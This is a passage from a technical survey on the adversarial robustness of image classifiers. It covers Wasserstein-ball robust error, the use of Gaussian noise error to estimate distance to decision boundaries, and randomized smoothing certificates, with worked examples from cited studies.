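Another simplification is that the Gaussian classes differ only in their means, which makes a linear classifier optimal. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* gives a toy problem where a linear classifier isn't optimal. Images in one class contain a vertical line and are very slightly brighter overall, while images in the other contain a horizontal line and are very slightly darker. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the pixels, but it then relies on brightness. For images of 2 by 2 pixels with a brightness offset of 0.05, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes its prediction. A quadratic classifier that detects the direction of the line also gets every image right, and changing its prediction takes a perturbation of length 0.71. The handwritten 4s and 5s show the same pattern. The linear classifier had a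 standard error of 7.0% and an average distance to a change of label of 0.08, while the most robust of the more flexible classifiers had a standard error of 0.5% and an average distance of 0.32. On such data, a short distance is partly due to the classifier, unlike in the worked example.

Real images don't fill the cube evenly either. Ding and colleagues calculate that if they did, with ten equally common classes, any classifier with a standard error of 0 would have a robust error of at least 94% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. As a counterexample from real data, they rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 and trained a network with a standard error of 2.35% and a proof that its ℓ∞ robust error was at most 3.00%. On the original MNIST, the same method could only get the robust error down to 37.70%. Rounding leaves the digits legible, so it is a milder, real version of the invertible map, but one that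 makes attacks harder.

Finally, a problem with two classes is simpler than one with ten. Dobriban and colleagues consider three Gaussian classes in a row, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the images, and find that robust error can be lower if the classifier never predicts the middle class. If the strip of inputs assigned to the middle class is narrower than 2ρ, the attacker can move any point in it out of the strip, so the best robust classifier has either a wider strip or none. As a result, a tiny change in the class proportions can make a wide strip disappear suddenly. The best standard classifier also never predicts the middle class if that class is rare enough, but its strip shrinks to nothing gradually.

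## The worst distribution within a Wasserstein ball

An attacker who perturbs test images also changes the distribution they come from. In the Gaussian model, the most damaging attack moved the two class means closer together. We can therefore describe an attack as choosing a new test distribution near the old one, and measure the classifier's standard error on the new one. The result depends heavily on how we define "near". For the ten images introduced earlier, a radius of 0.25 gives an error of 30% under one common definition and 68% under another.

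### Distance as the cost of moving probability

To turn a distribution D into another distribution Q, one has to move probability from some images to others. A transport plan specifies how much probability goes from each image x to each image x′, and moving it costs more the further apart the two images are. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. It comes in different orders p:

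$$W_p(D,Q)=\inf_{\text{plans}}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|x-x'\|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the average length of a move, the distance of order 2 is the root mean square length, and the distance of order infinity is the largest length. Moving any probability between labels makes the distance infinite, so a picture of a cat can change but keeps the label "cat".

The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ is the set of all distributions Q within distance ρ of D. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, use that name for the highest standard error over the ball:

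$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(D,Q)\le\rho}\;\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x)\neq y\big]$$

The Wasserstein distance of order p never decreases as p grows, as Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) note in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*. For a given radius, the ball is therefore smallest at order infinity and largest at order 1, where the worst-case error is also highest.

### Limiting the largest move

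With order infinity, the Wasserstein robust classification error equals the ordinary robust error. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, note that this follows readily from the definitions. Suppose an attacker takes every image that has a misclassified image within distance ρ, moves it to that misclassified image, and leaves the rest alone. No move is longer than ρ, so the new distribution is in the ball, and its standard error equals the robust error. No distribution in the ball can have a higher standard error, because every misclassified image in it came from an original at most ρ away, and that original is already counted in the robust error. For the ten images at radius 0.25, the Wasserstein robust error is again 30%.

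Another technicality, besides the case of an error just out of reach, is that the images within ρ of a very irregular error set might not have a well-defined probability. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) compares adversaries who perturb individual images with adversaries who perturb the distribution, and studies when they achieve the same error. Liu and colleagues prove equality for a continuous loss and a continuous classifier, which doesn't directly cover classification error because it jumps from 0 to 1. Neither technicality matters for a finite test set and a network with continuous scores, provided that ties between labels count as errors. The error set then includes its boundary, so the nearest error is always attainable.

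### Limiting the average move

With order 1, the attacker has a total budget to divide among the images. Each of the ten images carries a probability of 0.1, so moving one of them by a distance r uses 0.1 × r of the budget of 0.25. Every move that reaches an error raises the error by the same amount, 10 points, so the attacker should start with the cheapest. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, identify this as a fractional knapsack problem, for which the greedy method is optimal:

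| Distance to error | Cost of moving the image | Budget used so far | Error so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 67.8% |

After six images, 0.07 of the budget is left, but moving all of the seventh image's probability would use 0.09. The attacker moves 0.07/0.09, or 78%, of it, which adds 7.8 points. In the new distribution, this image appears in its perturbed form 78% of the time and in its original form 22% of the time. Under order 2, squared distances count against a budget of 0.0625, and the same procedure gives 55%.

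The attacker therefore more than doubles the error at the same radius by reallocating budget between images. The mislabelled image doesn't need to move, and the three images furthest from an error aren't worth moving, so their budget can go to other images. The image at 0.9 moves 3.6 times the nominal radius.

The difference can be even larger in the Gaussian model. For the classifier with a standard error of 1.0%, a worst-case perturbation of length 0.27 to each image gave an error of 2.0%. If 0.27 limits only the root mean square length of the perturbations, the worst-case error is 12%, and if it limits only their average length, the error is 25%. Mehrabi and colleagues derive the formula for order 2 and show that with ℓ2 distances and independent coordinates of equal variance, the linear classifier with the lowest standard error also has the lowest worst-case error. Under ℓ∞ distances,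 minimizing one error can conflict with minimizing the other, as it did for ordinary robust error.

### The same calculation as a minimum

The greedy calculation has a dual form, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number t. Ho-Nguyen and Wright take it from earlier work by Blanchet and Murthy. With r(x, y) for the distance to error, the worst-case error for order 1 is

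$$\inf_{t>0}\Big\{\rho t+\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;1-t\,r(x,y)\}\big]\Big\}$$

Here t is the penalty per unit of distance an image moves. Causing an error adds 1 and moving an image subtracts t times the distance, so only images less than 1/t from an error are worth moving. Any t gives an upper bound on the worst-case error. For the ten images, t = 1 gives 68.0%, and the best choice, t = 1/0.9, gives 27.8% + 40% = 67.8%, which matches the table.

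The second term, 40%, is also the average of the ordinary robust error over all radii from 0 to 0.9. In general, the range is 0 to 1/t. The order-1 error can therefore be computed from the whole curve of robust error against radius. It is another summary of that curve and adds no new information about the classifier.

Another form uses the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes. In this case, it is the average distance to error among the share α of images closest to an error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that

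$$\text{worst-case error}\le\alpha\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\alpha\cdot\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r)\ge\rho$$

The closest 67.8% of the ten images have an average distance of 0.369, and 0.678 × 0.369 = 0.25. At α = 100%, the formula gives the average of all ten distances, 0.74, which is the radius at which an order-1 attacker can cause an error on every image. Ordinary robust error reaches 100% only at a radius of 2.0.

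At very small radii, one fragile image can determine the worst-case error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that this error is then the standard error plus ρ/η, where η is the smallest distance among the correctly labelled images. For the ten images, η is 0.1, so a radius of 0.01 raises the worst-case error from 10% to 20%, while ordinary robust error at that radius is still 10%.

### Errors measured on trained networks

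Nobody knows the exact distances to error for a large network, so Le and colleagues use a two-stage attack. The first stage looks for a nearby error for each image by taking small steps that raise the score of a wrong label relative to the correct one. When the prediction changes, it repeatedly halves the last step to find a point close to the boundary. The second stage divides the budget among the images, as in the table above.

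They tested 18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes) and ImageNet. For a small CIFAR-10 network trained for robustness, with ℓ∞ distances and a radius of 8/255, their best attacks gave these errors:

| Quantity limited to 8/255 | Error |
| --- | --- |
| No perturbation | 15.4% |
| Largest move | at least 44.5% |
| Root mean square move | at least 74.8% |
| Average move | at least 87.1% |

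AutoAttack was the strongest attack on this network when the limit applied to the largest move, but not in the other two cases. An attack designed for a fixed radius is not designed to find the nearest error, and under an average limit any unnecessary distance wastes budget. Dividing the budget well also mattered. For order 2, an existing Wasserstein attack reduced accuracy to 46.7%, and the same attack with refined error points and an optimized budget reduced it to 31.4%. The new search method reduced it to 25.2%.

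Some of the moves may be large enough to change the true label. The search allows moves of up to 32/255, and *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* found that CIFAR-10 classes were already hard to recognise at 30/255. But the average over all images is 8/255, and about 72% of them are moved, so the average move among those images is at most about 11/255. Most of the 87.1% is therefore probably real error, though the exact share is unknown.

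### Cross-entropy and classification error can disagree

Attacks and training methods usually maximize or minimize a surrogate loss rather than classification error, which is flat almost everywhere and so gives no direction in which to search. The most common surrogate, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It changes with the network's confidence even when the predicted label, and therefore the classification error, stays the same.

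This can make an attack on a single image fail. Suppose there are ten labels, and one perturbation lowers the probability of the correct label to 40% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The prediction is still correct, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.92. Another perturbation gives the correct label 49% and one wrong label 51%. The prediction is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.71, so an attack that maximizes the loss selects the first perturbation and misses the error.

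Le and colleagues' first theorem shows that the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball ranks classifiers in the same order as classification error, for every finite dataset, radius and pair of classifiers, only if the loss is essentially classification error itself. For each label, the loss must take one value on all correct answers and a higher value on all wrong ones. These values may vary by label, but the difference between them must be the same for every label. Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the loss that AutoAttack uses alongside cross-entropy do not meet this condition.

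Their second theorem shows that, at any positive radius, there are datasets on which a classifier with a robust error near 100% has a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one with a robust error of zero. An example with two labels shows why. One classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 51%, so it makes no errors and has a loss of 0.673. An attacker can lower the other classifier's probability for the correct label to 49% on nine images in ten, but it stays at 99.9% on the rest. The second classifier has a robust error of 90% but an average loss of only 0.642.

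These theorems require only that such cases exist, so they don't show how often trained networks behave this way. Le and colleagues compared the small CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the test set. One of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the small network, for all three orders. They also found single images on which one network was wrong with a lower loss than another network that was right, but they selected those images to show this effect. These results are evidence that the mismatch occurs in practice, but they don't show that it is common.

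A surrogate can still be useful for training. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) studies whether driving the worst-case surrogate loss to its minimum over all classifiers also drives robust error to its minimum. A loss could have that property and still rank two imperfect networks in the wrong order. Le and colleagues recommend using surrogates to search for errors but maximizing classification error when dividing the budget, which seems sensible.

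### Which real shifts fit in a ball

A bound over a Wasserstein ball applies to every distribution in it. For a real shift, the bound is useful only if the ball is large enough to contain the shifted distribution but too small to contain much worse ones. In the Gaussian model, for example, random noise of length 29 raised the error from 1.0% to 2.0%. The order-2 distance between the clean and noisy distributions is only 7.3, because the optimal transport plan stretches each class outwards from its mean instead of adding noise. But an attacker can make the classifier get every image wrong within a radius of only about 2.5. Any ball around the clean distribution that contains the noisy one therefore has a worst-case error of 100%, far above the noisy distribution's actual error of 2.0%.

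Pixel distance is also a poor guide to how much a picture has changed. Raising every colour value by 0.1 brightens a CIFAR-10 image slightly and moves it a distance of 5.5, about as far as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically does.

Rare but large changes can make a ball of order infinity too permissive. If 2% of images move by 20 and the rest stay as they are, the average move is only 0.4, but a ball of order infinity that contains this shift also allows every other image to move by 20. Aolaritei and colleagues avoid this with a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, which limits how far most of the probability may move and lets a chosen share move any distance. They intend the distance limit for local changes such as image texture and the free share for changes in the population. The worst-case error is the ordinary robust error at the chosen distance plus the free share, up to 100%. For the ten images,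 a distance of 0.25 and a free share of 5% give a worst-case error of 35%.

Fixed labels rule out another common shift, a change in class proportions, because probability can't move between labels. If a disease becomes more common, the new distribution of scans is infinitely far from the original, even if the scans within each class look the same as before. Making the distance between labels finite can allow such shifts, but it also lets the attacker mislabel images.

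The main alternative to a Wasserstein ball is a ball based on an f-divergence, which compares how probable each image is under the two distributions and ignores how far apart images are. Around a finite test set, such a ball typically only reweights the existing images, so it can't represent a perturbed image. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) says the advantage of Wasserstein distances is that they can compare distributions with no images in common. That makes them a natural choice for perturbations, but measured natural shifts, such as those between ImageNet test sets, needn't resemble the worst case in any ball.

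### Choosing the radius

In high dimensions, nobody has nearly enough images to set ρ by measuring the distance between training images and images from the place where the classifier will be used. For example, if two separate samples of 10,000 images are drawn from the same Gaussian model with d = 3,072, the true distance between their distributions is zero. But two images of the same class are typically 78 apart, and even an image's closest match in the other sample is usually more than 70 away, so the measured distance would be over 70. In this model, a radius of 2.5 is enough for every image to be misclassified.

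Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the exact choice of ρ doesn't matter for training if ρ is small enough. Below a threshold, minimizing the order-1 worst-case error always selects, from the classifiers with the fewest training errors, the one with the largest margin on the images it classifies correctly. If the images are weighted equally, the threshold is that margin divided by the number of images. The threshold for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, is one 50,000th of the margin, so this result gives little guidance about radii of practical size.

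With the conditional value-at-risk form, a user can instead choose an acceptable error rate and calculate the radius. The closest half of the ten images have an average distance to error of 0.22, so if 50% error is acceptable, the classifier tolerates an average move of 0.11. At 30%, it tolerates only 0.03. This replaces an arbitrary radius with an error rate that a user can judge, but the user can't tell from the classifier's distances to error whether real images will shift by more than 0.03.

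## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers in Gaussian noise

Error in Gaussian noise is easy to measure by adding noise to each image and counting the mistakes. Robust error is much harder to measure. Ford and colleagues investigated whether error in noise predicts robust error. For a linear classifier the prediction is exact, and they found that it roughly holds for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If a network mislabels even 1% of the noisy copies of an image, it probably also mislabels some image very close to the original.

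### The distance implied by a noise error

Take an image x that the classifier labels correctly, and suppose that the error set near x is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary. Let r be the distance from x to this boundary, and let u be the direction of length 1 that leads straight to it. Now add Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ per colour value. As with the linear classifier, only the component of the noise along u matters. The classifier gets the noisy image wrong when this component exceeds r, so the noise error for this one image is Φ(−r/σ). Solving for r gives

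$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{noise error})$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326.

Ford and colleagues consider a 1% error rate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest error 0.23 from the original input. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. On CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

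The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the noise error falls. At σ = 0.1, reducing the noise error from 1% to one in a million only increases the distance from 0.23 to 0.48.

### How well the formula fits trained networks

Networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against attacks. For CIFAR-10 they used networks trained in three ways: on ordinary images, on images with Gaussian noise, and by adversarial training, which perturbs the training images at each step to raise the loss. For ImageNet they used only Inception v3 networks trained with and without noise, because nobody had yet released a robust ImageNet network. When training with noise, they varied σ at random between 0 and 0.4.

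For each test image, they found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps to raise the loss while staying within a fixed radius, which they set to 1. If every decision boundary were flat, the distance to the nearest error would always be 2.33 times σ.

Most images lay close to this line. But each plotted point was a median over 50 images, so single images could lie further from it. Noise training and adversarial training both increased σ and the distance to error, though noise training increased σ more and adversarial training increased the distance more.

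The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, with errors further away than the formula predicts, possibly because an image can have several boundaries around it. If nine other classes each had a flat boundary at the same distance, in perpendicular directions, a 1% error rate in noise at σ = 0.1 would imply a distance of 0.31, compared with 0.23 for a single boundary. PGD can also overestimate the distance, since it may miss the nearest error.

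Ford and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices of the image space for particular images. The table compares the formula with the attack for two of their main examples and a third from their appendix:

| Image | σ | Noise error | Distance from the formula | Distance found by attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, mislabelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.115 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet, mislabelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.247 | 0.189 |
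| CIFAR-10, appendix | 0.05 | about 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |

For the "frog" image, Ford and colleagues print a predicted distance of 0.081, which doesn't match their formula. That distance would require a noise error of 2.1%, so they may have misplaced a decimal point. With the corrected figure, the predicted distances are within 40% of those the attack found for all three images, although the noise is 14 to 160 times as long as the attack's perturbations.

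In both main examples, the error found by noise and the error found by the attack belonged to one connected region with a nearly straight edge. But for the ImageNet picture, a panda, an attack that could aim for any wrong label found a much closer error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at a distance of 0.024. If that boundary were flat, noise at σ = 0.08 would produce "indri" 38% of the time. Ford and colleagues don't report how often noise produced that label, but if the rate was well below 38%, the boundary must bend away from the image. In some of their other slices, the two errors are in different classes.

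### A bound on distances from noisy images

The half-space formula depends on the shape of the error set. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for an error set of any shape, but it concerns a different distance. Let μ be the noise error for an image x, and let t be any distance. Then

$$\Pr\big[x+z \text{ lies within } t \text{ of an error}\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{t}{\sigma}\Big)$$

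with equality when the error set is a half-space. If μ is below 1/2, setting t to −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side 1/2. At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within that distance of an error. With a noise error of 1% at σ = 0.1, half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23 of them, whatever the classifier.

This is the same 0.23 as before, but measured from the noisy copies instead of the clean image, which can be much further from any error. Suppose a classifier is right on every point within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong on every point beyond that. About 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 land outside this ball, so the noise error is 1%. Half of the noisy copies lie within 0.17 of an error, which satisfies the inequality, yet the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error. The inequality therefore doesn't prove that a network with some noise error has adversarial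 examples close to clean images. The evidence for that is the experimental fit to the half-space formula.

Ford and colleagues also tested how close real networks come to the bound. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each image, ran PGD from each copy and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the largest the bound allows. It could therefore hardly increase unless the networks made fewer errors in noise. At σ = 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 requires an error rate in noise below one in 3 million. At σ = 0.6, a median distance of 5 requires a rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

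### How flat the boundary has to be

Earlier theory had suggested why the linear rule might work for networks. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d ratio between random and worst-case perturbations also holds for nonlinear classifiers, provided the boundary between two classes doesn't curve too much. To measure curvature, they find the largest ball that touches each boundary point from either side without crossing the boundary. The curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls, so a flat boundary has curvature zero. They exclude the corners where several classes meet, which can be sharp even for a linear classifier.

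The example with a 1% noise error shows roughly how flat the boundary must be. If the boundary bends equally in all directions with radius R, then at a sideways distance L it has shifted by about L²/(2R). The noise moves the image 5.54 sideways, and the nearest error is only 0.23 away. For the shift to be as small as 0.23, R has to be 66, which is more than the diagonal of the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images (55). For the formula to be accurate, R would have to be much larger still. Sharp bends in a few directions have little effect on its accuracy, though, because the noise moves the image only about 0.1 in each of them.

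Curvature is difficult to estimate numerically in high dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices of the boundary, which looked nearly straight except near the corners. They also checked their predicted distances on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the predictions were accurate. This is good evidence that the rule works for typical directions, but it doesn't rule out strong curvature in directions that the slices missed.

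Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The projection of u onto such a subspace is typically √(m/d) times as long as u, so the shortest successful perturbation in the subspace has length r√(d/m). If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the worst case, whereas a perturbation in a purely random direction on ImageNet has to be hundreds of times as long. In one demonstration, they combined copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", at various positions and sizes, into a perturbation that made a network mislabel a photograph.

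*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces low curvature with a weaker condition, that the boundary lies between two parallel planes near its closest point to the image. This allows the many small creases in the boundaries of modern networks. The result also covers other kinds of noise. If every colour value changes by an independent random amount up to some limit, that limit has to exceed the worst-case ℓ∞ budget by a factor of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ to change the classification, where w is now perpendicular to the boundary. The same ratio determined the ℓ∞ robust error of the linear classifier, and it is about 0.8√d for a randomly oriented boundary. Rounding colour values produces this kind of noise, and Franceschi and colleagues correctly predicted that networks would tolerate a lot of rounding.

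With correlated Gaussian noise, the factor depends on how much of the noise lies along w. Noise concentrated in the directions a classifier relies on can cause as many errors as white noise with a much larger norm.

### Networks that seem stable under random noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Ford and colleagues. They found networks that withstood almost all random noise but failed under small attacks, and they argue that random noise is a poor way to detect adversarial examples. The disagreement is mostly about the length of the noise. For a flat boundary, the noise error depends on how many times longer the noise is than the distance to error:

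| Noise length divided by distance to error | Noise error, CIFAR-10 | Noise error, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 67 million | effectively 0 |
| 20 | 0.3% | effectively 0 |
| 50 | 13% | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 100 | 29% | 0.005% |

Sutton and colleagues used noise at most 10 times as long as the attack, while the noise in Ford and colleagues' example is 24 times as long as the distance to the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues prove that if this ratio stays fixed, the chance that a random perturbation crosses a flat boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. An ImageNet network can therefore pass a million random tests with noise 10 times as long as a successful attack.

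On CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. They attacked each image, and if the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations with lengths up to a chosen multiple of the attack's length. The typical network had a test accuracy of 95.8%, and attacks succeeded on 90% of test images. At least one of the 2,000 random perturbations also succeeded on 0.17% of those images when the maximum length was twice the attack's, 2.6% when it was five times and 41% when it was ten times. For ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, attacks succeeded on 94% of images, and random perturbations up to ten times as long succeeded on 2.5% of those.

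These shares are much lower than the attacks' success rates, but far higher than a flat boundary would produce. According to the table, at least one of 2,000 random perturbations at ten times the distance should succeed on about one CIFAR-10 image in 30,000, but at least one succeeded on 41% of images. Most likely, the attacks often missed the shortest perturbation. If an attack's perturbation is 1.6 times as long as the shortest one, at least one of 2,000 random perturbations should succeed about half the time. Boundaries that bend towards the image would also raise the share.

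Finding a nearby error with short noise takes an enormous number of samples. Ford and colleagues instead increase σ until errors become common and use the formula to calculate the distance to the boundary, which takes perhaps a few thousand samples per image. However, their method relies on the boundary being nearly flat out to the length of the noise.

The apparent stability also requires a gap between the classes. In one of Sutton and colleagues' models, each class fills half of a ball, and the flat faces either touch or have a gap between them. In high dimensions, most points lie very close to these faces. Random perturbations of a fixed length almost never carry a point across a gap, but if the faces touch, they change the label with a probability that doesn't vanish as the dimension grows.

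### Training on noise, failed defences and MNIST

Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images, an obvious remedy if errors in noise imply nearby errors, nearly eliminated errors on the noisy training images but not on new ones. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images and only 77.5% on noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. For comparison, an ordinary network classifies 95% of unperturbed test images correctly.

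These errors are spread across many images, not confined to a few difficult ones. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1% in noise. By the half-space formula, each of those images is within a distance of 0.31 of an error.

It is less clear whether noise training lowers robust error at all. Ford and colleagues reported a moderate improvement. Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. They used different networks and tests, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

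Testing in noise can also reveal defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that tried to remove adversarial perturbations by methods such as compressing, denoising or randomly resizing the image. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only made the attacks fail, by depriving them of useful gradients, and left the errors in place. Testing in noise doesn't require gradients, so it would have given an early sign of the problem with little computation.

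This check can give the wrong answer, however. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network was more robust to small ℓ∞ perturbations than an ordinary one, but less accurate in most kinds of noise:

| MNIST test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unperturbed | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, p = 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
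| Random smooth distortions | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding, in which the network has learned to treat each pixel as either black or white. If the cut-off is 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can't push a purely black or white pixel across it. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of such pixels across, or 37 out of 784. Under thresholding, the region around an image where the network is correct is shaped like a box that fits the ℓ∞ attack, so the half-space formula no longer applies.

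### Architecture and sensitivity to noise

The networks in Ford and colleagues' study are now old. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained networks on ImageNet with and without Gaussian noise. They scored each network by how many places it rose or fell in the accuracy ranking when they added the noise. Many of the networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches before processing it. Kim and colleagues conclude that large patches and low input resolution make a transformer more robust to noise, and that networks based on CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions, are less robust than transformers trained on labelled images.

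The accuracies suggest a different conclusion about patch size. All the networks in this table are base-size transformers, and the first four come from the same training recipe:

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy in noise | Places gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patches of 8 pixels, resolution 224 | 85.8% | 73.5% | 27 |
| Patches of 16 pixels, resolution 224 | 84.5% | 71.2% | 65 |
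| Patches of 32 pixels, resolution 224 | 80.7% | 65.3% | 327 |
| Patches of 16 pixels, resolution 384 | 86.0% | 70.9% | −79 |
| CLIP, patches of 16 pixels, resolution 224 | 85.9% | 70.8% | −74 |

When Kim and colleagues added noise, the network with the largest patches gained the most places in the ranking, but it also lost the most accuracy and had the lowest accuracy in noise. It could gain so many places because it started far down the ranking. The network with the smallest patches is the best choice for someone who expects noisy images.

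The evidence on resolution is better. In several pairs of networks, the one with higher resolution was more accurate without noise but less accurate with it. For one older transformer, accuracy in noise was 60.9% at resolution 224 and 54.9% at 384. Kim and colleagues attribute this to shrinking, which averages out part of an image's noise. They make a similar argument for average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their mean and so divides the variance of independent noise by the size of the group. To test this argument, they trained ResNet-50 networks on five smaller datasets with either average pooling or max pooling, which keeps only the largest value. Average pooling raised accuracy in noise from 27.3% to 43.1% on photographs of aircraft, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on photographs of birds.

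CLIP's weakness in noise is also mainly a fall in rank. Among transformers with patches of 16 pixels, the four CLIP networks had accuracies of 67% to 71% in noise, within the 61% to 75% range of the four trained on labelled images. Kim and colleagues attribute the weakness to CLIP's preprocessing, which divides colour values by about 0.26, where the other transformers divide by 0.5. This makes the noise reaching the network up to 1.91 times as large. When they switched six sets of CLIP weights to the 0.5 scaling and trained them further on pictures of cats and dogs, accuracy in noise rose by 6 to 22 points.

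Rescaling can't fully explain this large improvement, because it enlarges the image and the noise equally. The same change in scaling improved two networks trained on labelled images by only about a point, so the effect seems to depend on the weights as well. Kim and colleagues didn't attack any of these networks, so the results don't show which ones have lower robust error.

### Calculating robust error from noise error

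Even if decision boundaries were flat, average accuracy in noise wouldn't determine robust error. An image would count towards robust error at radius ρ if its own error rate in noise were at least Φ(−ρ/σ). Robust error would be the share of images that reach this threshold, and this share can differ greatly between classifiers with the same average noise error.

Two classifiers with the same average noise error can have very different robust errors. Suppose both have an average noise error of 1% at σ = 0.1. The first mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of every image, so every image is 0.23 from an error, and its robust error at radius 0.25 is 100%. The second has 2% of its images right at the boundary, where it mislabels half of the noisy copies, and it almost never makes mistakes on the rest. Its robust error at the same radius is about 2%. The squared-error bound in *Robustness of neural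 networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* has the same problem because it also averages over a whole dataset.

Measuring the noise error of each image separately solves this problem, but choosing σ involves a compromise. With noise at σ = 0.1, determining whether an image has an error within 0.5 would require detecting a noise error of about one in 3.5 million. At σ = 0.25 the threshold is 2.3%, which is much easier to measure, but a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10 then has length 13.9, and the boundary has to stay nearly flat over that distance.

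Ford and colleagues' results suggest that this calculation gives a reasonable estimate of robust error for ordinary networks. It is less reliable for networks trained to resist a particular attack, and it is never a guarantee, because an image can have a small pocket of errors very close to it that none of a thousand noisy copies lands in. Getting a guarantee from noise requires replacing the network's own prediction with one made by randomized smoothing.

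## Randomized smoothing and the radius it guarantees

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one whose predictions come with a guarantee. To label an image, it adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent label. The original classifier f is the base classifier, and the vote is the smoothed classifier g:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr_{z\sim N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+z)=c\big]$$

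Suppose the top label has a probability of at least p, where p is above 1/2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote then returns the same label for every perturbation δ with

$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The theorem holds for any base classifier, however irregular its decision boundaries. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for this method, but with a smaller radius.

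### Why a half-space is the worst case

Imagine an opponent who designs the base classifier. The opponent has to give label A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, but wants A to get as few votes as possible once the image has moved to x + δ. For any point v, the probability density of the noisy copies of x + δ, divided by that of the noisy copies of x, is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(v-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

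This ratio depends only on how far v lies in the direction of δ. The opponent should therefore give label A to the points furthest back in that direction, which lose the most probability when the image moves, and another label to everything else. The border between the two regions is flat and perpendicular to δ, so the error set is a half-space. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing.)

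The component of the noise along δ has standard deviation σ, so A gets a share p of the votes at x if the border is σΦ⁻¹(p) away. After the image moves towards the border by ‖δ‖, A still gets

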